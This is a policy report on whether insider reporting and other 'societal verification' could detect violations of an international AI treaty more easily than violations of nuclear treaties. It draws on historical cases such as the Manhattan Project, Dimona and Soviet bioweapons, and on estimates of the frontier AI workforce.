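# Whether concentrated AI talent makes societal verification more feasible than for nuclear weapons

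## What is societal verification, and what is claimed for it in AI?

Societal verification is the detection of treaty violations through information from citizens and workers, rather than from official inspectors or technical sensors. The idea developed in work on nuclear disarmament. Researchers who study possible treaties on artificial intelligence have since adopted parts of it, and their work suggests an argument that it should be more feasible for AI than for nuclear weapons. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, depends on a small pool of specialists. These specialists change jobs and know people in other countries, and many of them can be identified from public information. According to the argument, if some of them went to work on a banned system, somebody would find out.

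### What states have to verify

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process that lets the states in an agreement assess one another's compliance. Without it, a state that would otherwise accept a limit may refuse because it fears its rival will cheat.

Inspectors check that what a state has declared is accurate and look for what it has left out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how this works for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure it on site, and rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find anything undeclared. Finding undeclared sites has proved harder than checking declared ones. The IAEA's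 earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, though each secret programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect inspectors to look for data centres that break agreed limits and for unauthorised training runs. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves an AI model. Treaty drafters can state a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

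Inspections need the consent of the state being inspected. States can use national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and signals interception) without that consent, but these mostly detect what is observable from outside, such as waste heat or a missile test. Insiders, meaning anyone whose work gives them access to information about a project, including contractors and suppliers, may know what a building is for or that a declaration is false. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, also saw an advantage in timing, because the people who make nuclear weapons could report them during research or production, when other states still have time to respond. Satellites and seismic sensors detect the weapons later, when a state tests or deploys them.

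Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among national technical means, since one government can try to win over another's insiders without its permission. It is better to keep the two separate, because whistleblowers, unlike satellites, have to be persuaded to pass on what they know.

The idea of societal verification dates from the late 1950s, when Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn independently proposed that ordinary people report violations to an international authority. WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* traces it through the legal scholars Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn to the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who took it up again after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), Rotblat argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make such reporting a legal right and a civic duty in every member state. He thought technical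 verification could police cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals but not a total ban, because under a ban even a few hidden warheads would give a cheating state great power. Some later writers use the term more broadly. Bansak (2012), for example, includes computer analysis of social media.

Portnoy set four conditions for a reporting system to work. Enough people must be willing to report, and they need a safe channel. They must learn of the violation and recognise it as one. The authority that receives the reports must be able to tell true ones from false ones.

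Workers can report a violation only if they recognise it. Portnoy cites an estimate that even the V-2, a relatively simple rocket, had over 80,000 parts, so no government could keep every potential reporter out of the factories, but then asks how many of those workers would know they were helping to break a treaty. A government can keep that number low through compartmentalization, dividing work so that each person learns only what their task requires. Societal verification therefore depends on informed insiders, who know enough to recognise that the work breaks the agreement. A technician who repairs a data centre's cooling system is an insider but may not know what the chips are computing.

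Portnoy's model for handling false reports was the European Commission on Human Rights. It had received more than 4,600 petitions since 1953 and had rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused government for comment. So screening reports is feasible, but a treaty body should expect many that don't merit investigation.

### The argument for AI

The argument about AI is a composite of statements that different authors made for different purposes, and none of them states it whole. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

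1. Few people have the skills to do frontier AI research.
2. Those people move between employers.
3. They have professional and personal ties in other countries.
4. Their names, jobs and publications are largely public.
5. So if some of them worked on a prohibited AI project, knowledge of it would be more likely to surface than knowledge of a secret nuclear weapons programme.

The premise about size has the clearest support. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, had earlier suggested that states could perhaps track the activities of a good share of the top researchers. Both papers come from the Machine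 Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers advocate an international halt and so have some reason to hope that states could police one, although Scher is frank about the obstacles. Scher also says the point holds only while people still drive the research. It would be undercut if AI systems did most of the work with little human labour.

There is much less evidence that AI researchers change jobs often. Scher and colleagues propose that a treaty body monitor where researchers are employed, and they cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. This gives a reason to monitor job changes, but it doesn't show that they are common among AI researchers. If they are, the argument is somewhat stronger, because everyone who leaves a project takes knowledge of it with them. A government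 could respond with exit controls, which let it stop named people or groups from travelling abroad.

The premise about international ties goes back to Rotblat. He expected that once governments had closed or converted the weapons laboratories, scientists would again know where their colleagues were and what they were working on, so the leaders of a secret project would find it hard to disappear unnoticed. AI already has some of the openness Rotblat hoped for in physics, through published papers and large conferences, though its leading companies keep many of their methods secret. Ties abroad also give frightened insiders somewhere to go.

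The easiest premise to check is that AI researchers are publicly visible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the contributors named by developers for several well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists come close to the register of scientists that Rotblat wanted watchdog groups to compile, but they cover only part of the industry. Scher and colleagues could not find enough detail to count the technical contributors at Anthropic or xAI.

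### How the knowledge gets out

A violation can come to light when someone reports it, accidentally leaves traces of it, or gives it away under questioning.

A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation to an authority, a journalist or the public. Rotblat's optimism about whistleblowers rested partly on a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. At least half of the respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and scientists and engineers were more willing (84 per cent) than everyone else (69 per cent). But answering a poll carries none of the risks of reporting a violation. Beri and Baker (2026) studied actual whistleblowers and found that they faced retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, and that reporting often harmed their careers.

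Only 13 per cent of those whistleblowers reported anonymously. Rotblat wanted the authority to ignore anonymous reports, to guard against hoaxes, while Scher wants anonymous channels. Rotblat's rule would seem to lose few reports, but a study of whistleblowers leaves out people who kept quiet because they had no anonymous way to report.

Outsiders can also detect a violation from the traces it leaves, without an insider having to take the risk of reporting it. Rotblat suggested that scientists watch for a specialist who changes workplaces or stops publishing, for an institute that hires more young researchers than its stated purpose explains, and for bulk purchases of certain equipment. Scher adds that some violators might publish their findings out of conviction. A small and publicly visible workforce helps this kind of detection most, because outsiders have fewer people to follow and already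 know many of their names.

Verifiers can also interview employees. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers reveal a violation on purpose, whereas interviewees may reveal one by accident if their accounts don't match. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Regular interviews would also help people who want to talk. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined government might block its employees from contacting verifiers, and suggest scheduling in-person meetings to get around this. But interviewees can agree on a story and stick to it, and scientists have not established that polygraphs reliably detect such lies.

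### Declared developers and covert projects

How much societal verification helps depends on whether a declared developer or a covert project is breaking the rules. A declared developer is an AI organisation that the treaty's inspectors know about and monitor. OpenAI or DeepSeek would probably be one under a future treaty. A covert project is prohibited AI work whose existence is hidden from the inspectors.

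At a declared developer, inspectors can ask for a staff list, interview the people on it and make sure they all know how to report a violation. Many employees could still work near a violation without recognising it, because it would be one forbidden activity inside a mostly lawful business. With a covert project, inspectors don't know whom to interview, and the people in charge have probably chosen staff for their loyalty. Inspectors would therefore rely mostly on a report from someone inside the project or in its supply chain, or on a trace such as a group of well-known researchers going quiet.

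Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be most effective against covert projects, while automated checks, such as software that reviews a company's code, would work better at declared organisations. Insiders therefore matter most where inspectors have the least contact with them. Covert projects may also leave little physical evidence. Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, and cites a finding that developers had worked out around half of the innovations in two leading models using less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and would be easier to detect.

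### The trouble with small numbers

Most writers on societal verification have relied on violations involving many people. Baker and colleagues argue for whistleblowers and interviews on the grounds that large groups find it hard to collude without a leak, and they say a small, well-vetted and closely watched team could defeat both methods. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers. Rotblat argued that citizen reporting would work better for nuclear weapons than for other kinds, partly because making them takes many specialists and complex facilities. Portnoy thought that neither superpower could build enough missiles to upset the balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing, but that a "small cabal" could evade a total ban by assembling three or four warheads.

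Proponents argue that AI's small, concentrated workforce makes societal verification more feasible. A smaller workforce has fewer people who could talk, so the argument holds only if each of them is much more likely to talk or be noticed. The disclosure rate is the chance per year that one insider reveals the secret, deliberately or accidentally. A project with a tenth as many informed insiders needs roughly ten times the disclosure rate to run the same risk of exposure. Proponents cite AI workers' mobility, foreign ties and public visibility as reasons the rate in AI might be that much higher.

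The sources conflict partly because they use "small" for different groups. Scher means everyone in the world who could do the work, and a small pool is easier to watch. Baker and colleagues mean the staff of one secret project, and a small staff leaks less. Detection would be easiest if few people could do the work and any serious project needed a large share of them. It would be hardest if a project needed only a few dozen people whom nobody was watching.

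### Better than nuclear, or good enough?

AI insiders might expose a prohibited project more readily than nuclear insiders did, but still not reliably and early enough for states to stake their security on it. If nuclear insiders seldom revealed anything, AI insiders could do so twice as often and still be a poor basis for a treaty.

The nuclear comparison can also make AI verification look easier than it is. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests, so nuclear inspectors have never had to depend on insiders alone. AI research offers fewer physical signs. Even if AI insiders are a better source than nuclear insiders, more violations could go undiscovered overall in AI because the other sources are worse.

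How reliable verification must be depends on how much harm one missed violation could do. Rotblat thought that verification that was 90 to 95 per cent effective was generally acceptable for other weapons, but that a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons needed an error of very nearly zero. By the same reasoning, states could accept unreliable reporting by insiders if a small covert project could not seriously undermine the rule. A ban on building superhuman AI is a much harder case. Scher and colleagues, who propose such a ban, expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers and interviews would be, and would use them alongside monitoring of the chips.

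## When have insiders exposed secret nuclear programmes?

Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes only a few times, usually after the programmes had run for years, and more often to a foreign government than to the public. These cases are an imperfect test of societal verification. The wartime American bomb project and Israel's programme broke no treaty that their governments had joined, so the people who revealed them were not reporting violations. Iraq, Iran and the Soviet Union had signed treaties, so their programmes are a closer parallel to violations of an AI agreement.

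### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs, employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. Turnover was high. The big construction sites lost 17 to 20 per cent of their workers in an average month, and even the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, lost 6.6 per cent.

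This turnover counts against the argument that a mobile workforce can't keep a secret. Hundreds of thousands of people left the project before the war ended, and nearly all of them did not know it was building a bomb. *What Was the Manhattan Project?* (Phelan, 2015) quotes *Life* magazine's 1945 estimates that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms and no more than a few dozen in the country knew its full meaning. The lower figure must refer to people who could see the entire programme, since Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, employed hundreds of scientists who knew what they were making. Even so, informed insiders were probably only about one per cent of the workforce.

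Information still leaked from the atomic bomb project during the Second World War. The Federation of American Scientists (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, reports from the project's official history that security officers investigated over 1,500 cases of loose talk or mishandled information. Most seem to have been careless. In one case, investigators traced a series of sermons about the devastating energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

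The worst press leak of the Manhattan Project came from John Raper, a *Cleveland Press* columnist on holiday. In March 1944 he published a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico. It named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, mentioned reports of huge explosions, and repeated gossip that no mechanic there ever finished a job before passing it to someone else. Raper's informants guessed that the laboratory was working on poison gas or a beam that would stop aircraft engines. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the laboratory's security chief thought nobody could have prevented the story, because thousands of local people had worked on the site. Censors stopped other publications from following it up. There is no sign that Germany or Japan used the story, which Wellerstein attributes partly to luck.

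So the division of labour hid the purpose of Los Alamos much better than its existence. In 1944 nobody had the right to inspect the site. Under a treaty with inspection rights, knowing that the site existed might have been enough, since a story like Raper's would give inspectors a good reason to ask for a visit.

The insiders who understood the bomb and revealed it told the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and came to Los Alamos with the British team. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he approached the Soviets in New York in 1944. They separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in 1949. Both acted mainly from political conviction, and neither tried to tell the public. Hall thought it dangerous for one country to have the weapon alone. The Soviet physicist Georgy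 Flerov had already inferred a secret project from the disappearance of American papers on fission.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had security staff listen to telephone calls and read mail. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. The official history nevertheless congratulated them, as its compilers believed in 1944 that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from foreign agents (Federation of American Scientists, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

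Codebreakers eventually found the spies by reading old Soviet telegrams. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that Soviet intelligence had made a procedural error in using a cipher that should have been unbreakable. American analysts began recovering messages in 1946. Fuchs confessed after British officers confronted him, and served nine years of a 14-year sentence, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Hall went free because prosecutors had little other evidence and the US government would not reveal the codebreaking in court. The government kept the intercepts secret until 1995. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the public learned of a fourth Los Alamos spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

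Joseph Rotblat, who later advocated citizen reporting, also worked at Los Alamos and left without speaking out. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that he joined because he feared Germany would get the bomb first, and asked to leave in late 1944 once it was clear that Germany had given up. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets. He refuted it by checking its dates, but the chief of intelligence still insisted that he discuss his reason for leaving with nobody. The agreed explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who had been left behind in Poland.

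Rotblat also asked why colleagues with similar motives had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that scientists with a social conscience, like these, were a minority, and that the rest were content to let others decide how to use their work. His account is a reason not to assume that scientists who disapprove of a project will say so publicly, although the same people might have spoken out about a banned weapon in peacetime.

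The Soviet bomb programme involved about 600,000 people, according to estimates cited by Wellerstein, yet the West learned of its success from radioactive debris that an American aircraft collected after the 1949 test. American intelligence had thought a Soviet bomb was probably years away.

### Israel's reactor and Vanunu

Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s. The United States, which would have objected, found out in the summer of 1960. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), the director of an Israeli oil company mentioned the project to an employee of an American firm installing a small research reactor elsewhere in Israel, and the employee told the American embassy. By then construction had gone on for about two years, and more than five years had passed since Israel's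 leaders decided to seek a nuclear option.

This was gossip between people loosely connected to the project, and none of them seems to have meant to expose anything. The United States had also received earlier clues. In 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an experimental reactor, but American analysts assumed he meant the small one they already knew about. In 1959 Norway told an American official that it had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, which some reactors need, but the memorandum never reached senior officials in Washington. When American officials asked questions in 1960, a French official denied everything, and an Israeli official improvised a story that the site was a textile plant.

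Cohen and Burr think the project might not have survived if the United States had discovered it a year or two earlier, when pressure on France and Norway could still have stopped it. By the end of 1960, Eisenhower had weeks left in office and did not want a public quarrel. The discovery also did not settle what Dimona was for. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes an American report from that December that correctly said the site would include a plant for extracting plutonium. But every later American assessment Burr and Cohen know of treated the matter as unsettled until the late 1960s.

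Mordechai Vanunu, who exposed Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1986, is the closest example in nuclear history to the whistleblower Rotblat had in mind. Dimona employed about 2,700 people by Vanunu's account, as the Nuclear Weapon Archive notes, and only about 150 of them worked in the underground plutonium plant. Vanunu was a technician there until November 1985, when he and 180 other workers were laid off to cut costs. Security staff were already uneasy about his contacts with Arab students.

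Vanunu went abroad and told the London *Sunday Times* about the plant. His story was unusually easy to check because he had smuggled in a camera and taken more than 60 photographs. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), the newspaper's report, says that journalists questioned him for four weeks and took the evidence to nuclear scientists, including Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. The scientists calculated that Israel had made 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the earlier estimates. The plant had operated for about two decades in a bunker beneath a dull-looking building, which hid it from satellites and from the Americans who visited in the 1960s. Twenty-five years later, Glaser and Miller (2011) still relied on Vanunu's data to estimate how much plutonium Israel had made.

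Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. According to Amnesty International, he spent the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement. Israel kept its nuclear weapons after his disclosures.

### Iraq and Iran

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. After Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium that came to employ several thousand people. IAEA inspectors visited the research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the declared material, while staff elsewhere on the site worked on enrichment. No insider publicly exposed the programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

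Iraq's secret programme was exposed after the country's defeat, when a ceasefire resolution gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. An Iraqi engineer reached American forces in the north of the country and described large magnets for separating uranium isotopes, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and that most analysts considered obsolete. Laboratories had also found telltale uranium particles on the clothes of Western hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying off the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The engineer had told inspectors what to look for, but they also had the particles and photographs as evidence.

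Baker says this failure drove governments to strengthen the whole inspection system. The IAEA's stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, let inspectors follow up suspicions at undeclared sites and give them wide authority to interview people in a country's nuclear programme.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq feared what he would say, so it led inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. It then admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash effort to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

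Inspectors deserve some of the credit that Kamel often gets for exposing Iraq's biological weapons. They had found that Iraq imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995, a month before he defected, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney omitted this in 2002 when he cited the defection as evidence that defectors taught the West more than inspections did. Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and gunmen from his own clan killed him within days.

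An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, roughly two years after construction began. The group credited its own network inside Iran. If so, insiders exposed the plant. But American officials said they had already been watching the site, and journalists later reported that Israeli intelligence had found it and given the information to the exiles to publish. The group described the plant only as a place for producing nuclear fuel. That December, independent analysts used commercial satellite images to identify it as a probable centrifuge plant for enriching uranium.

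No public evidence conclusively supports any of these accounts. If the Israeli version is right, the original source could have been a recruited engineer, an intercepted message or a satellite. Natanz therefore shouldn't count as a clear case of an insider exposing a violation, though people often cite it as one. Building the plant was also not yet a breach, because the rules that applied to Iran at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. IAEA officials visited in February 2003, and the agency later found nuclear work that Iran should have declared.

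### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a secret can't be kept if many people work on it. When the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors and had already started expanding its programme, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that the programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak, about half of them at Biopreparat. Many were scientists who must have realised that they were working on dangerous germs, but it's less clear how many knew that the purpose was attack and not defence.

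An accident did once give outsiders evidence of the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Reports reached Russian émigrés within months, and the American government raised the matter publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found this plausible until 1992, when a team visited the city and mapped the victims to an area downwind of the plant.

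No insider confirmed the offensive programme until October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. That month Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. Pasechnik described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments believed the account but kept it quiet. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to several institutes in 1991, where their hosts continued to deny the programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Alibek moved to the United States that year and gave American officials a much fuller account, but did not speak publicly until 1998.

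According to Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), the Soviet authorities gave staff cover stories suited to their rank, and told senior people that the United States also had a secret biological weapons programme. Alibek believed this until he toured old American facilities in December 1991. An insider who knows all about a violation may see no reason to report it if they think the other side is already cheating.

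### Informants who were wrong

The most damaging false informant was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom Western intelligence agencies called Curveball. He arrived in Germany in 1999, asked for asylum, and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories that made biological weapons. The Germans passed on reports but would not let American officers question him. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the story at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 as an eyewitness account.

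A few days later, UN inspectors visited a site that Janabi had described and found a solid wall where trucks were supposed to drive in and out. The invasion still began in March. The CIA was able to question Janabi in 2004 and withdrew the reports. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up and said his aim was to bring down Saddam Hussein.

Like Janabi, an Iraqi major whom an exile party had introduced to American intelligence described mobile laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the major a fabricator in May 2002, but the claim still appeared in Powell's speech because the warning had not reached its drafters. Another defector, Adnan al-Haideri, told journalists in 2001 of hidden weapons facilities beneath villas and a hospital, but American searchers found none after the war. The exile group behind the Natanz announcement also has an uneven record. In 2015 it announced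 a secret enrichment site near Tehran, but independent analysts checked the evidence and did not find it credible.

These people had some of the same motives as truthful informants. Defectors often hate the government they left and need a new country to take them in. Exile groups collect information because they want someone to act on it. So a treaty body couldn't discard every report from someone with an interest in the outcome, because that would have ruled out Kamel's too.

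The opposite error, dismissing insiders who were right, also occurred before 2003. James Risen reported in *State of War* (2006) that the CIA sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to ask what they were working on, and all of them reported that the programmes had ended. The agency had better access to informed insiders than a treaty body could usually expect, but its analysts did not act on what it learned. Vanunu's photographs, the uranium on the hostages' clothes and the wall at the Iraqi site all helped people to check an insider's story without relying on the insider's credibility. Insiders who report that a programme doesn't exist rarely have such evidence.

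### How much came from insiders

| Programme | Workforce | Who understood it | How long the secret held | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak | Around 1,000 knew it involved atoms | Hardly at all from Moscow; about 3 years from the public | Spies told Moscow; the US government told the public |
| Israel, Dimona | About 2,700 | About 150 worked in the plutonium plant | About 2 years for the site; some 20 for the plant | Gossip reached the US embassy; Vanunu told a newspaper |
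| Iraq, before 1991 | Several thousand | No reliable figure | About 9 years | A defector and inspectors, after a lost war |
| Iran, Natanz | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | About 2 years | An exile group, perhaps with Israeli information |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 60,000 | No reliable figure | Over 14 years after the treaty took effect | Pasechnik told Britain |

The size of a programme's workforce predicts very little about how long it stayed secret. Israel's nuclear programme went longest before an insider deliberately exposed it, and had about 150 people in the critical building, but the Soviet biological weapons programme lasted almost as long with hundreds of times as many employees. Whether insiders could leave the country seems to have mattered more. Vanunu, Kamel, Pasechnik and Alibek all left their countries before they talked. Hall and Fuchs informed while still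 at work, but they had a foreign intelligence service to carry the material.

A disclosure to a foreign government can still serve a treaty, since the other parties are the ones who need to know. But a friendly government that receives an insider's report may never share it with the treaty's other members. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information private to protect relations with Gorbachev, and the United States kept its worries about Dimona mostly to itself.

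Insiders were most useful for explaining what a site was for. By late 1960 military attachés had photographed the dome of the Dimona reactor from outside, but it took Vanunu to show what was happening underground. Satellites could likewise photograph a Soviet institute without showing whether it made vaccines or weapons. For nuclear programmes, the first hint often came from trade. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted and found thousands of centrifuge parts on board, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Insiders helped there too, because the CIA had informants in the smuggling network that supplied the parts. Baker gives a smaller example of trade evidence from Syria, which said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, although the shipping papers listed a different use.

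The public record may undercount insiders, because the intelligence agencies whose tips the IAEA relies on publish little about how they learn things. Some of what they credit to satellites or "sources" probably began with an engineer or supplier whose name they still protect.

### The programmes nobody has heard of

A larger bias works in the opposite direction, because historians can study only the programmes that somebody eventually revealed. If other programmes never leaked, dividing the number of known disclosures by the number of people in the known programmes gives a disclosure rate that is too high. Baker's count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes only the known attempts.

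South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s, when satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, but nobody confirmed the bombs until President F. W. de Klerk did so in 1993. If the government had stayed silent, other countries might still only suspect that the bombs had existed.

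The record is probably missing few nuclear weapons programmes, because a bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium and usually large plants to make it. Biological weapons programmes leave less evidence, so the record could be missing a substantial number of them. Russia has never opened the main military laboratories of the old Soviet programme to foreign inspectors, and most of what outsiders know about them still comes from a few people who left.

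## How many people would know about a prohibited AI project?

About one in 18 workers at Dimona had a job in the secret plutonium plant, and perhaps one in 100 people on the Manhattan Project knew what the work was for. A count of AI insiders must likewise separate the people who know what a project is for from everyone else who works on or near it. Nobody has published such a count for AI. Published estimates of the whole AI workforce range from a few thousand people to tens of millions, depending on whom they include.

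### The published estimates

Scher and colleagues first counted the contributors whom developers name when they release a model. They found 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, a total of 2,708. They then raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies with enough talent to matter. Their other estimates count broader or narrower groups of people.

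| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to lead the development of a frontier model | Under 150 | One executive's judgement |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, rounded up |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies |
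| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI coding sites and online courses |

In 2025, David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget. That figure reflects one employer's opinion, and a government with fewer people to choose from might accept a lower standard.

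The chip figure is the least reliable. The ten companies' headcounts add up to 896,000, but Samsung and Huawei account for more than half of that, and most of their employees make phones, televisions and network equipment. Scher and colleagues themselves suspect that the chip industry has only a few thousand crucial researchers.

Scher's overall estimate of tens of thousands isn't based on a calculation, but it is plausible because it falls between the number of company staff and the number of conference attendees. It is a rough estimate of how many people a treaty body might want to track, and far fewer would know about any one project.

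### Staff, researchers and the team behind one model

Scher and colleagues' estimate of 5,000 technical staff across the frontier AI companies is already about a year old, and the companies have grown quickly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives a consistent total of 4,747 for June. Anthropic alone now has more employees than the estimate for all the frontier companies, although its total includes non-technical staff such as salespeople and lawyers.

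It is hard to tell from outside how many of the 5,300 do research. Anthropic's *Join the team*, a page for job applicants, says that researchers and engineers share the title "Member of Technical Staff", so nobody could count the researchers from job titles on a networking site. It also says that engineers are often the first authors of the company's papers. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, a later recruitment page, adds that about half of the technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning.

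That last figure weakens the claim that only a small, fixed group can do this work. If half the technical staff of a leading developer came from other fields, the pool of possible recruits is much larger than the group doing the work today. But the newcomers joined teams full of experienced colleagues. A new project that hired only outsiders would probably struggle, so it would still need some people who already do this work.

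Contributor lists are a better guide than headcounts for developers like Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, reports its employees as one total, and DeepSeek, which is a private company. They also better reflect the size of the team behind a single model, which is what matters here. Baker and colleagues counted 85 "core contributors" for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini, or between 30 and 57 per cent of everyone named for each model.

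Each company decides who counts as core, so the range from 85 to 712 partly reflects different crediting practices. The lists also leave people out. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits Microsoft's cloud division with designing and managing the computers but names none of the division's staff. Product teams, suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres don't appear either, and some of them could report certain violations.

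The three Chinese lists are the most relevant to a covert project. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each named fewer than 200 people for models that were close to the frontier at the time. A government that wanted a strong model would need at most hundreds of researchers and engineers, and it could choose who worked on the project.

### Comparing like with like

The 125,000 people on the Manhattan Project were its entire labour force, including construction crews. Comparing that figure with a few thousand AI researchers, who are only the designers in their field, doesn't show that AI has a tiny workforce.

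AI researchers are best compared with the bomb designers. Los Alamos had hundreds of designers and a frontier model has between 85 and 712 core contributors, so the teams are about the same size. But AI researchers are spread across half a dozen or more developers in at least two countries, and the world has more of them than the United States had bomb designers in 1945. On this basis, AI talent is no scarcer than nuclear talent was, and it is much less concentrated in one place.

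The people who make chips, generate power, and build and run data centres are the AI counterparts of the enrichment workers at Oak Ridge and the construction crews. This part of the AI workforce is probably larger than its nuclear counterpart. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the few people who can design and train frontier models as the tip of a very large pyramid, in which most of the workers below them serve the models to users, maintain data centres or fit AI into businesses and governments. The data centre campus at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, had several thousand construction workers on site in 2025.

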